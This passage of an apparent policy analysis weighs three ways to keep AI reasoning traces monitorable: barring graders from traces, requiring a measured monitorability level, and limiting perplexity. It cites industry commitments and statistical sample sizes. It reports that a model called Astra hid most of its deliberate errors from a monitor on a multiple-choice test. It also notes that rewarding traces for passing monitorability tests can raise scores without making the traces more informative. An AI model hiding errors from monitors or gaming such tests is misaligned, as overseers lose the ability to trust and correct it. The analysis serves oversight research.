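A grader, a new architecture or better pretraining can each make a trace uninformative, and the trace is equally unhelpful to an investigator in every case. A ban on a training method addresses only one of these causes, while a required level of monitorability covers them all.

| | Keep traces from graders | Require a level of monitorability | Limit perplexity until monitoring improves |
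|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | Direct pressure from graders, including accidents | Measured losses from any cause | Stronger pretraining |
| Misses | Spillover, imitation, architecture and pretraining | Losses outside the tests | Most changes during RL |
| Outside verification | Inspect graders' inputs and code | Run tests on complete traces | Score base models on shared data |
| Cost of complying alone | Usually low | Potentially high | Potentially very high |

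A ban is easier to state precisely. An assessor can apply the two checks on graders that Redwood proposed. The checks require access to a company's training systems, but the result is hard to dispute and can come before training ends.

A rule that requires a result needs more definitions, because whether Astra met it would depend on the tasks, the trace length and the monitor. Astra could not hide long calculations, but it hid most of its deliberate errors on a multiple-choice test. Averaging the two results could conceal the weakness on the multiple-choice test.

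The tests would also have to be large. Suppose a standard requires a monitor to catch at least 90% of planted violations. If the monitor catches 93 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 98%, so the result does not establish that the model meets the standard. If it catches 372 out of 400, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 90.5% to 95.5%, which is entirely above 90%.

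Developers already have some shared tests. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability suite so that other companies can report results, and it has added scores to the system cards of older models, going back to o3. Some of the tests use private or restricted data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the whole suite. Publishing the tests makes results easier to check but also makes it easier to train models on them.

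If a model falls short of a required score, its developer could reward traces for passing the tests, and the score might rise without the traces becoming more informative about anything else. OpenAI's penalty experiment failed in much the same way. A required score therefore needs tests that the developer does not train on, which means restricting training methods too.

### Complying alone

A company gives up relatively little by keeping reasoning traces from graders. It loses some quick improvements in apparent behaviour, and perhaps the chance to use rewards that would make traces more informative, but it can still use any architecture and as much pretraining as it likes. Maintaining a level of monitorability could require it to reject an efficient architecture or pay for longer traces, and a perplexity limit could stop it from training its next base model at all.

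OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and it describes a "real competitive cost" to doing so. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that developers can be cautious without falling behind competitors. OpenAI also benefits if its rivals slow down, so its support for shared limits is not purely about safety.

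By early December 2026 the joint steps were voluntary or still being planned. Altman says the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 committed companies to establishing standards and best practices, and he hopes a discussion of perplexity will help. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Legislation could go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented proposals for laws on the pace of frontier development a few hours before OpenAI published its 30 November post. OpenAI's post leaves open how its limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.
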